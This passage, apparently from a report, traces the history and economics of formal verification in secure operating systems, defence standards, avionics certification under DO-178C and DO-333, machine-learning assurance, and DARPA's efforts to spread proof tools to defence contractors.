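The cost of that work is unusually well documented for another system, LOCK, because government contractors had to keep detailed time records. The NSA's evaluation center commissioned LOCK in 1987 to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) found that the formal work added about 58% to the development cost of the security-critical software. Its figures imply an increase of about 22% in the labor on all of LOCK's software. If a typical A1 project cost this much extra, the added sales from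 a market 5% larger would not cover it. The whole project cost about $23 million up to 1992. With as few sales as SCOMP had, a company would have needed more than $760,000 from each customer to recover the development cost alone.

Formal methods uncovered 68% of the security flaws that the team detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. But when the team turned LOCK into a product that carries email between networks at different security levels, formal methods could have detected only 14% of all the flaws the team found. The specifications covered secrecy but not performance or availability, so a mail server that met them could still crash.

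LOCK never went through an A1 evaluation because its team had by then become a small company, Secure Computing, which could not afford the revisions that evaluators might demand. The company instead gave its specifications and proofs directly to customers, who used them, along with independent testing, to get LOCK approved for classified networks. Military and government sites used it from 1994.

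Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, came closer to a commercial A1 product. It conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full external field tests began only in late 1989. By then the hardware was nearly obsolete. The kernel was designed for many users sharing one central machine, while customers were moving to individual workstations. To save time, the engineers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to network computers, and potential users complained. American export controls would have made the kernel hard to sell even to close NATO allies.

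The team was confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Lipner, the responsible manager, canceled the project in 1990 because he judged that the product would be unprofitable. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers. His history of the Orange Book is therefore partly a defense of his decision, but IBM made a similar choice when it gave away its B2 version of the Xenix operating system instead of continuing to sell it.

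Evaluation was slow and hard to predict. Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Vendors also found they had misunderstood the rules. A draft of the Orange Book had listed IBM's RACF, an add-on for its mainframes, as an example of C2, but RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files would be free of data from deleted ones. Vendors and evaluators argued for years over questions such as whether a channel between two programs counted as a "named object". By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding design documents even for C2 products, though the Orange Book required very little documentation at that level.

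Meanwhile, demand for secure products was weaker than officials had suggested. A participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that government requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, "and then they would be waived, watered down." MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, so procurement officers bought cheaper and newer ones, and the smaller market raised the price of secure products further.

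### C2 by '92 and the Common Criteria

The Orange Book's C2 class did get vendors to act. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, a policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, and agencies found it hard to buy one that had not passed. But C2 required no proof, and its security features were close to those ordinary products already offered. A rating could also be narrow. In 1996 Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to machines that had no network connection and had their floppy drives disabled. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the same features without the policy.

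European governments wrote their own criteria. British critics objected that the Orange Book tied assurance to features, which left no suitable class for a simple device that did one thing with very high assurance. Around the end of the 1990s, the international Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and the European scheme, mostly following the European approach. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor states what its product does, and evaluators separately assess how much evidence supports the claim.

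The Common Criteria grade this evidence at seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. EAL1 requires basic functional testing. EAL4, about the highest level that ordinary commercial products reach, requires methodical design, testing and review. EAL5 and EAL6 add semiformal descriptions of the design, written in a restricted notation with defined meanings. EAL7 requires a formally verified design but, like A1, does not require a proof of the code.

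In the first years, evaluations under the new scheme produced as much paperwork as before. When independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, it became clear that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. The member governments eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit, and replaced them with short lists of required features and tests. In 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. This is strong evidence against grading ordinary products by their documentation, but it is little evidence about the value of proof, because hardly any of these products came with one.

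### Defence Standard 00-55 and SHOLIS

The British Ministry of Defence's interim Defence Standard 00-55 of 1991 went further than the Orange Book. It required safety-critical software to have a formal specification, a formal design, and formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. Suppliers objected that this was not possible with existing technology.

The British software company Praxis Critical Systems wrote the software for SHOLIS, a system that tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. SHOLIS compares sensor readings with the limits for that type of helicopter and sounds an alarm if conditions exceed them. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues say they believe it was the first project completed under the full demands of the 1991 standard. Three of the paper's four authors worked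 for Praxis, so they had a commercial interest in the answer to its title question.

The engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation based on set theory, and proved properties of it before they wrote the program. For the main safety property, they proved that the system always gives the correct warning after it stores the sensor values, compares them with the limits, and produces an output. They also proved that it gives no false alarms, because a false alarm could prevent a helicopter from landing when it needs to. They then wrote the program in SPARK, a subset of Ada that leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as pointers. Tools generated about 9,000 statements to prove about the code. About 3,100 concerned its functions and safety, and the rest concerned the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero. The tools proved about three quarters of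 the statements automatically.

The whole project took 19 person-years and produced about 27,000 lines of code, not counting comments and annotations. The team recorded where it found each fault that could have ended up in the delivered system. *Fault Breakdown*, a summary of the project hosted by the University of Texas, gives the shares of faults and effort. The last column is the share of faults divided by the share of effort.

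| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit testing | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration testing | 1.25% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance testing | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.8 |

Most of the remaining faults turned up while the engineers were designing and writing the software. The two kinds of proof together found 21% of the faults with 7% of the effort, and testing found 40% with 37%. The specification proofs revealed operations that contradicted themselves and combinations of inputs that nobody had considered. These results support Neumann's view that the greatest benefit comes from checking the design.

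The comparison somewhat favors the specification proofs, because they were done early, when there were more faults left to find. The code proofs were done after much of the unit testing was complete, which put them at a disadvantage. Nobody had compared the severity of the faults, and most of those found by code proof were very unlikely to occur in use, but one was serious. A proof failed because the program could enter a state that the safety argument had ruled out, and a developer then reproduced the problem by pressing a few buttons on the test system.

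Testing was still necessary. Validation tests often found faults in the original requirements, and unit tests found errors in two critical calculations where the proof tools could not analyze rounding. The compiler once allocated memory in a way the SPARK rules were meant to prevent, and an engineer who could read machine code wrote a script to detect it.

SHOLIS disproved the claim that the standard was impossible to meet, but a rule also needs a buyer who checks compliance. A separate team at Praxis reviewed the code proofs and a sample of the specification proofs, but the customer reviewed none of the proofs. The ministry revised the standard in 1997 and replaced it in 2004 with a new version of a companion standard, 00-56, which required a safety case and let suppliers choose their methods. In the 2010s the ministry reused the number 00-55 for a new standard but did not restore the general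 requirement for formal methods.

### Tokeneer

The NSA tested similar methods on a smaller scale in the early 2000s. It asked Praxis to rebuild part of Tokeneer, an experimental system that checks a person's smart card and fingerprint before unlocking the door to a secure room. The NSA wanted to know whether a company could meet the higher levels of the Common Criteria at a reasonable cost. Praxis again used Z and SPARK and wrote about 10,000 lines of code in 260 person-days.

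Tokeneer's developers produced about 38 lines of code a day, compared with six or seven on SHOLIS. The comparison is rough, because SHOLIS was a complete system for use on warships and Tokeneer was a research exercise. After the NSA made the code, specifications and proofs public in 2008, outside researchers found only a handful of defects. Tokeneer is good evidence that the methods had become affordable for small programs, but it was a research contract and did not require any supplier to use them.

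### The Ada mandate

In the 1970s the Defense Department was paying to maintain software in hundreds of programming languages. It sponsored a new one, Ada, to replace most of them and to catch more mistakes. An Ada programmer can declare that a control-surface angle must lie between −30 and 30. If the program then tries to store 100 as the angle, it raises an error instead of sending the value to the motor. An error in flight can itself be dangerous, so SPARK lets engineers prove in advance that the error will not occur.

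A 1987 directive made Ada the Defense Department's common language for new software, and from 1991 Congress required it by law "where cost effective". Commercial products were exempt, and other programs could apply for waivers. The defense market was large enough for companies to build Ada compilers, but far smaller than the commercial market, which was moving to C and C++. Those languages had more programmers to hire and cheaper tools, so programs always had a good case for an exception. In 1997 a National Research Council committee advised the Pentagon to keep the requirement for custom warfighting software, but the Pentagon dropped the mandate entirely that year.

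### When a rule creates supply

The same evaluators offered the C2 and A1 grades to the same industry, but vendors had much less reason to pursue A1. The government required agencies to buy C2 products, and vendors could meet the requirement with small changes to products they already sold. For A1, vendors had to make a separate and costly product, and the Orange Book neither funded its development nor guaranteed any sales. The rules for SHOLIS were much stricter than those for C2, but the ministry was paying for that system, so Praxis did not depend on later customers. A strict rule therefore seems able to create supply when the state pays for the development or guarantees enough sales to cover it.

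Waivers make the guarantee of demand less credible. Each one can be reasonable, since it gets the program a cheaper or more modern product. But waivers hurt suppliers who invested expecting the rule to hold, and later buyers who find that no one has made a compliant product. Export controls similarly hurt the VAX kernel by removing foreign customers whose orders could have helped pay for it.

Slow evaluation is worse when commercial products improve quickly. A computer could become obsolete during a five-year wait for a rating. A modern proof checker could do some of the evaluators' work in minutes, but it could not have settled the dispute over whether the rule's term "named object" covered a channel between programs.

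Defenders of these rules can argue that sales are too narrow a measure, because work done under the rules produced tools and skills that outlasted them. LOCK introduced "type enforcement", a table that fixes what each group of programs may do to each type of data and that users cannot override. It became the basis of a commercial firewall called Sidewinder, and the Linux security system SELinux uses the same idea. Lipner saw little use of SELinux outside specialized national security applications, but Android phones have relied on it since the mid-2010s. Huang and colleagues list later projects that used the SPARK tools, including the software of Lockheed's C-130J transport aircraft and the air-traffic control system iFACTS. The SHOLIS project also trained people, since only one of its four proof engineers had used the SPARK proof tools before.

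Lipner still thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it drew researchers into working on features customers never used. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who had done most to establish the evaluation center, was bitter about how the agency treated verification tools, which he compared to giant oak trees being killed by the agency's vines. The center required developers of approved tools to move them to Multics, an aging shared computer system, just as the rest of the field was moving to individual machines. The approved tools then became subject to export controls.

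## How avionics software is certified, and where proof counts

The Orange Book's higher grades saw little use, partly because agencies could buy computers with lower grades instead. Airlines have no such alternative, because an airliner cannot carry passengers until an aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), certifies it, including its software. Nearly all manufacturers get their software accepted by following DO-178C, a standard published jointly by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The first version appeared in 1982 and the current one in 2011. Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 once required proof, but DO-178C requires only evidence and leaves the choice of method largely to the developer. Aviation is therefore a test of whether a strict, well-enforced demand for evidence is enough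 to make suppliers adopt proof.

### From hazard to evidence

To begin certification, safety engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and rate the worst effect on the people on board. This rating sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code coverage required of the tests |
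|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some on board, or a badly overloaded crew | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor: for example, a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 | None |
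| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

Suppose an airliner's flight controls use the clamp routine from the drone's autopilot. If too large an angle could destroy the aircraft, the software is Level A. The engineers write a high-level requirement that every command must stay within −30 to +30 degrees. From this they derive low-level requirements precise enough to program from, and the clamp's contract could be one of them. They then write the code, compile it and load it onto the flight computer. Someone checks the result of each step against the previous one. Where an objective calls for independence, the checker cannot be the person who did the work.

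The developer must also document traceability, the two-way links between requirements, code and tests. An inspector can start from any requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. A line without a requirement is suspicious because it may do something nobody intended.

All this depends on correct hazard ratings and requirements. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C as an assurance case and found that it rests on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the wider system. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when these fail. The flight-control software followed its requirements and repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from one faulty sensor. Boeing had rated this failure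 as less than catastrophic.

The safety record is much better for what DO-178 does control, the implementation of software requirements. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reported that no one had attributed a fatality to faulty implementation since DO-178B came out in 1992.

### Measuring how much the tests cover

Developers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Take a simplified rule for opening the thrust reversers, which slow an airliner after landing:

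```
open = (left or right) and idle
```

Here "left" and "right" mean the wheels on that side are on the ground, and "idle" means the throttles are at idle. For Level C, every statement must run at least once, and a single test does that. Level B requires decision coverage, so the whole expression must be true in one test and false in another. Tests 1 and 4 below would be enough. But "right" is false in both, so both tests would pass even if the programmer had left "right" out of the expression.

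Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

| Test | left | right | idle | open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "left" and have different outcomes, so "left" affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for "right", and tests 1 and 4 show it for "idle". Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. For n conditions, it would take 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally takes at least n + 1.

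For most code, MC/DC needs about as many tests as trying every combination of conditions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives counts for the Level A software in five pieces of equipment from two airplane models. About 81% of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had only one condition, but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

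Full MC/DC can still miss a serious error. Suppose the programmer wrote an exclusive "or", which is true only when exactly one side's wheels are on the ground. All four tests would pass with full coverage, but the reversers would not open once both sides were down, as they are after every normal landing. A good tester would think of that case from the requirement, but the missing case may be much less obvious in an expression with dozens of conditions. An attempt to prove that the code matches the requirement would fail, because the proof must account for all eight combinations.

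Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* summarizes an industry survey in which many developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

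Suppose the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

To lower the bound to one in a billion per hour, T must be about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years, and any change to the software would mean starting the test again.

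In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take an average of about 114,000 years to appear. They also examined a shortcut, extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as engineers fix its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% after six fixes. From this trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

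Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions failed independently, the combination could be extremely reliable. But in the experiments Littlewood and Strigini cite, the versions failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

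Littlewood and Strigini also found that if a program runs for T hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should give even odds that it will run for another T hours without failing. Anyone who expects it to run for a billion hours after testing it for a few thousand must therefore have had good reason to believe this before the test.

The billion-hour target for airliners formally excludes software faults. Developers of Level A software have to show that they have met the 71 objectives, not that the software meets the target. Looking back at their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say this approach did not give them confidence, because authorities wanted a very low failure probability, could not verify it, and accepted an insufficient substitute. Other engineers have used the same mathematics to argue that DO-178B was right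 not to require the impossible. Littlewood and Strigini answer that regulators should then admit how limited their confidence is and decide openly how much risk to accept. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction supports their complaint. DO-178C often doesn't explain why meeting a group of objectives is enough to justify the conclusion, so in those places Holloway and Graydon could only assert that it is.

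Proof offers a way to avoid billions of hours of testing, because it is evidence that faults are absent rather than that failures are rare. Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for a "probability of perfection". If an assessor has good grounds to be 90% confident that a program contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe, the chance that it ever causes one over the life of the fleet is at most 10%. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would face about the same risk from a system that exactly met the billion-hour target.

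The 90% is hard to justify. An assessor would want to know how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that nobody was collecting this information. The assessor would also have to allow for wrong assumptions, like the one about cache operations that left a critical bug in verified configurations of seL4.

### What the DO-333 supplement allows

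Under DO-178B, a company that wanted to replace tests with proof had to persuade the certification authority to accept an alternative method. In 2011, RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that makes formal methods a standard option. A developer may use them for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many development and verification objectives. These objectives include showing that requirements are consistent, that the code complies with them, and that it handles abnormal inputs.

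DO-333 covers three families of tools: those that prove theorems from contracts, model checkers, and those that use abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation calculates a safe overestimate of what a program can do. For example, a tool might find that a variable always stays between 0 and 50, and conclude that it can safely index a list of 100 items. Because the result is an overestimate, the tool can also raise false alarms about errors that could never happen.

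Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, because nothing runs. DO-333 replaces it with four checks. For the clamp, the developer would have to show that:

- the proof covers the whole requirement, and every assumption, such as lo ≤ hi, has a justification;
- the requirements give a correct output for every possible input, as the clamp's three cases do for whole numbers;
- the result depends only on x, lo and hi, and not on some other data that the code was never meant to use;
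- no code lacks a requirement.

No practical tool is guaranteed to find all unreachable code, so reviewers have to look for it by means other than formal analysis. Formal methods also cannot discover every requirement that the engineers forgot to write.

Developers who use proof must still do much of the testing. A proof usually covers source code, but the aircraft runs machine code, so developers must show that the proved property still holds after compilation. They must also test the software on the real computer, where faults may come from the hardware or from how separately proved parts interact.

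Under DO-330, another companion document, developers must also provide evidence to "qualify" any tool whose output they rely on without checking. The requirements depend on the damage the tool could do. A compiler can introduce a new fault into the aircraft's software, so for Level A software it would need the strictest of five qualification levels, while a proof tool can only miss an existing fault and usually needs one of the two least strict. Moy and Ledinot write that qualifying a compiler takes so much effort that developers rarely do it, and check the compiled code instead.

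Certification rules already allowed proof, but this did not by itself bring proof tools into general use. NASA notes that formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, and it funded research to give suppliers examples they could copy. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 to show how to use the supplement. From 2014 to 2016 it paid Rockwell Collins to carry out a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a model checker, and published the results.

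### Airbus and Dassault

Airbus began using proof a decade before the supplement. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that the company has used a proof tool called Caveat in development since 2002. Caveat replaces unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, with "unit proof". An engineer writes the low-level requirements as contracts during detailed design. Once the C code is written, Caveat tries to prove that each function meets its contract, and an engineer examines whatever it cannot prove.

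Because Caveat works on source code, Airbus also analyzes the compiled code to check that the compiler preserved the proved properties. The company writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still tests whether the parts work together. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

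Other Airbus tools check properties that ordinary tests handle badly. One calculates an upper bound on how long a task can take, and another calculates how much memory it can use. Astrée, a tool based on abstract interpretation, can prove that a program of 500,000 lines has no run-time errors. Its developers nearly eliminated false alarms by specializing it for one family of control programs. When Souyris and colleagues wrote, Airbus was still validating the use of Astrée for future projects.

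The French manufacturer Dassault Aviation has experimented with proof for the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Its engineers wanted to know that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred of the software's internal assumptions, most of them about the range of a value. Engineers had previously argued for these assumptions by hand. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them automatically, and a theorem-proving tool handled the rest.

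Moy and Ledinot describe adopting proof as cost-effective for both Airbus and Dassault, but they give no figures. For Airbus, they report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. For Dassault, they say they could not compare the costs of proof and testing, because the company had never used tests for this purpose. The paper's five authors came from the two manufacturers, a research institute and two verification companies, including AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. Airbus's continued use of unit proof on several aircraft is better evidence that the method is cost-effective than the paper's claim, though it does not show how much the company saves.

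### Whether certification creates demand for proof

Published estimates of certification costs are poor. Moy and Ledinot write that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development, or almost 88% of the total, but this maximum is a poor guide to a typical project. A more common estimate is that verification takes more than half of the cost. Neither figure separates the cost of certification from the cost of testing that a careful company would do anyway. A better estimate would compare the cost of similar software developed with and without the standard, but manufacturers have little reason to run such an experiment or publish their accounts.

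Even a rough figure helps to explain why Airbus was interested. If certification requires expensive tests, there is money to save by finding a cheaper form of evidence. Suppose proof costs Sₚ to set up and Rₚ to repeat after each revision of the software, and testing costs Sₜ and Rₜ. If proof is more expensive to set up but cheaper to repeat, it pays off once the number of revisions exceeds

(Sₚ − Sₜ) / (Rₜ − Rₚ).

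An airliner's software goes through many revisions over decades, which fits Airbus's report that most of the benefit came in maintenance. A company with a short-lived product might never recover the initial cost. Most companies also already have test equipment and trained staff, and they need to keep both because they still have to run some tests under DO-333.

A company that proves its code correct for every input gets the same certificate as one that meets the same objectives with a few well-chosen tests, and airlines do not pay it more. Developers therefore choose between proof and testing on cost alone. The slow uptake of proof is consistent with this. *Practical Uses of Formal Methods in Development of Airborne Software* (2016), published five years after the supplement, still describes formal methods as potentially reducing verification costs.

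Certification creates a strong and reliable demand for evidence, and developers meet some of it with proof when proof is cheaper. Public research also contributed to the success of Airbus, which developed its methods with academic laboratories and through projects that included a French civil aviation program. Two measures could encourage more proof, though DO-178C includes neither. A regulator could stop accepting tests where they give only weak assurance, or a buyer could pay extra for the additional assurance.

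### How the military varies the rules

Military aircraft generally do not need a civil certificate. In the United States, each service decides whether its aircraft are safe to fly. The Air Force has an airworthiness authority at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, the Naval Air Systems Command issues the Navy's flight clearances, and the Army has its own authority. They share a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which lists criteria covering the whole aircraft, including its structure and software. Each program selects the criteria that apply and agrees with the authority on how to show compliance. A program can use DO-178C for its software, but the handbook does not require it.

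Military standards may also be lower for good reason. Littlewood and Strigini observe that protecting an aircraft from the enemy often requires sophisticated technology, while simple, conservative designs are better for keeping it safe from its own faults. A fighter with very reliable software but outdated defenses could be more dangerous to its pilot.

Unlike DO-178C, the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates software by how much control it has as well as by how severe an accident could be. If the worst outcome is catastrophic, software that acts on its own falls into index 1, the most demanding category, while software that only gives an operator information for a decision can fall into index 3. At index 1, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing, but formal proof is not required.

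A program can also skip some of this work. Its manager then has to record the software's contribution to risk as high and either pay for the missing work or ask a senior official to accept the risk. A commander who urgently needs an aircraft may have good reason to want this option. But this option means that suppliers of verification tools cannot count on demand, just as Ada compiler suppliers could not when programs could get waivers.

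In civil aviation, the manufacturer pays for certification. For military aircraft, who pays depends on the type of contract. The KC-46, an Air Force tanker derived from the 767 airliner, also needed FAA certification, and Boeing accepted a fixed price for it and bore the risk of overruns. European governments bought the A400M, which EASA certified under civil rules, so military customers helped pay for some of Airbus's unit proof.

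### Rules for machine learning

DO-178C does not suit learning-enabled components, which get their behavior from training on data. For a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, engineers can write a high-level requirement, but no contract describes what a runway looks like in pixels, and no one can trace any of the network's millions of numerical weights to a requirement. Structural coverage is easy to achieve but almost worthless as evidence, because the program repeats the same few lines of multiplication and addition. One image might run nearly all of the code, whether or not the network has learned to recognize runways.

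Since 2019, SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 have been jointly developing a standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for aircraft systems that use machine learning. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in operation, and favors starting with simpler, lower-risk uses.

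EASA went into more detail in NPA 2025-07, proposed guidance that it published for public comment in November 2025. The proposal focuses on AI that assists or works with people, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, shifts much of the evidence from the code to the data. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and measures how well the finished model performs on data it has not seen. Proofs about the network can add to this evidence, but so far they have worked best on small networks.

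The limit on testing also applies to such data. If a network identifies the runway correctly in all N independent images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/N. A million images without an error would therefore put the bound at about three in a million, but only for conditions that the images represent; images taken in summer provide very little evidence of how the network would perform on a runway under snow.

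## Why the armed services were slow to adopt the tools

Airliner manufacturers adopt proof when it is the cheapest way to satisfy a certifier. After HACMS ended in 2017, no comparable rule pushed American weapon programs toward its tools, so DARPA had to persuade them. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the success of HACMS led Congress to direct the Pentagon, in the 2019 defense authorization act, to study the program's methods. In 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee was still asking the Pentagon for a strategy to bring DARPA's tools into production.

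In February 2025, *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that DARPA had begun nudging defense managers to use its idle tools. Kathleen Fisher, who had helped run HACMS and was by then director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, blamed "learned helplessness". She said officials assumed that software would always have holes, waited for attacks to reveal them, and then paid billions of dollars for repairs.

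*Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), published on the Army's website in September, described the successes of the previous decade as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services." Mills, Kapadia and Price all worked with DARPA, so they had no reason to play down its record. The most favorable count is in *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software. It reports more than 20 successful transitions to weapon and other acquisition programs, but does not indicate how much of each system changed. For comparison, more than 80 programs use just one of the Pentagon's several routes for buying software.

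Shull gives four reasons for the slow uptake: specialists are scarce, the tools are hard to fit into existing development work, no policy rewards their use, and managers wrongly believe that the cost and delay would be prohibitive. Some people who sell formal methods dispute the last reason and think the managers are often right.

### Little reward for fewer flaws

Galois, which wrote the HACMS quadcopter's flight code, has tried to sell formal methods to many kinds of companies. In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, a Galois researcher recalls that most sales calls ended without a project. He concludes that clients were mostly rational, because the work would have cost them more than it was worth.

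One problem was that a large proof may deliver little until it is finished, while even a small testing budget usually finds some bugs. When clients asked Galois what a certain budget would buy in a certain number of months, the answer was often a few definitions. Galois would then propose four times as much time and eight times as much money, and most clients did not call back. Such delays fit badly with defense contracts, which reward timely delivery but not assurance. The Pentagon's newer rules for buying software add to the pressure by requiring programs to deliver working software at least once a year.

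Contractors have little reason to object to the slow adoption of these tools. When the government discovers a flaw in a fielded weapon, it usually has to pay for the fix, and the original supplier is well placed to get the work because it knows the software best. Even if no contractor leaves flaws in deliberately, a product with fewer flaws earns nothing extra. Galois describes a maker of high-assurance systems that believed its product was already more reliable than its competitors' and that neither won nor lost sales on security. The same company was struggling with compliance testing, which required its engineers to write millions of tests by hand. It could not sell the product without these tests, so it cared about anything that would reduce the work.

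Amazon's experience suggests that performance is another selling point for formal methods. In a 2025 keynote talk, *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World*, Fisher said that the company's verified code often ran faster than the code it replaced, and that it was easier to persuade managers to invest in performance than in security.

Assured Micropatching (AMP), one of DARPA's later programs, accommodates the habit of patching instead of trying to end it. Some military equipment runs software whose source code is no longer available. AMP tools translate the machine code into a form an engineer can edit, insert the repair, and produce evidence about the patched program for certifiers. In 2024 the Army tried the approach on an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Mills and colleagues report, without describing the attacks, that a red team that had broken into the vehicle could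 not make it do anything its operator had not approved.

### Engineers without the training

Large technology companies can hire people with doctorates in formal methods and reorganize their development process around them. Cofer (2024) points out in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* that defense contractors have a greater need for proof but have trouble recruiting such people. DARPA responded by building tools for the engineers that contractors already employ.

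The first attempt was Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), which aimed to make the HACMS approach repeatable. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes the tools that Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, built for it. The tools analyze a model of the system's design and list the security requirements it fails to meet. The engineer then chooses a remedy, such as a filter that discards malformed messages. The tools add the filter to the model, generate its code from its contract with a proof that the code satisfies the contract, and update the assurance case.

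CASE also addressed a weakness in HACMS, where the tool that generated the connecting code was mostly unverified. The replacement tool, HAMR, produces evidence for each system that every connection in the model has a corresponding path in the code, and that the code contains no other paths between components.

At the final demonstration, in December 2021, Collins used the tools to add wireless tablets for pilots and soldiers to one of its avionics systems. The new components checked each tablet's software before trusting it, filtered its messages, and flagged false reports of nearby aircraft. The product was realistic, but the people using the tools worked for Collins, which had led the tools' development.

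DARPA's PROVERS program tests the tools on users who are less receptive to them. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the defense contractor BAE Systems looked for tools its own software engineers would accept. The engineers had little interest in learning a new annotation language, so the team ruled out interactive provers such as Rocq from the start.

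It did try two tools that check contracts written as annotations in the code. One needed seven lines of annotation for a five-line loop that added the numbers from 0 to 9, partly to establish that the loop would end, which is obvious even to a novice. The engineers were used to thinking in test cases and found contracts unfamiliar. They also had no documented requirements for individual functions to translate into contracts. This seems to be common, since Galois titled a companion article *Specifications Don't Exist*.

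The problem with tools that need no annotations was that they gave many warnings and inconsistent results. Together they produced more than 160,000 warnings about the BAE software, about 40,000 of them in library code. When five tools were run on a short program with several known bugs, two reported nothing and the others gave 1, 3 and 17 warnings. The tool that gave 17 missed a memory leak that the tool that gave 3 found.

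Specialists get much more out of the same tools. CN, one of the two annotation tools that BAE tried, matured considerably during PROVERS. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), a Galois engineer reports using it to verify an existing network driver for a deployed system, on a tight schedule and budget. So the slow uptake seems partly due to a shortage of people who can use the tools, even where the tools are good enough.

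### Proofs that break when the code changes

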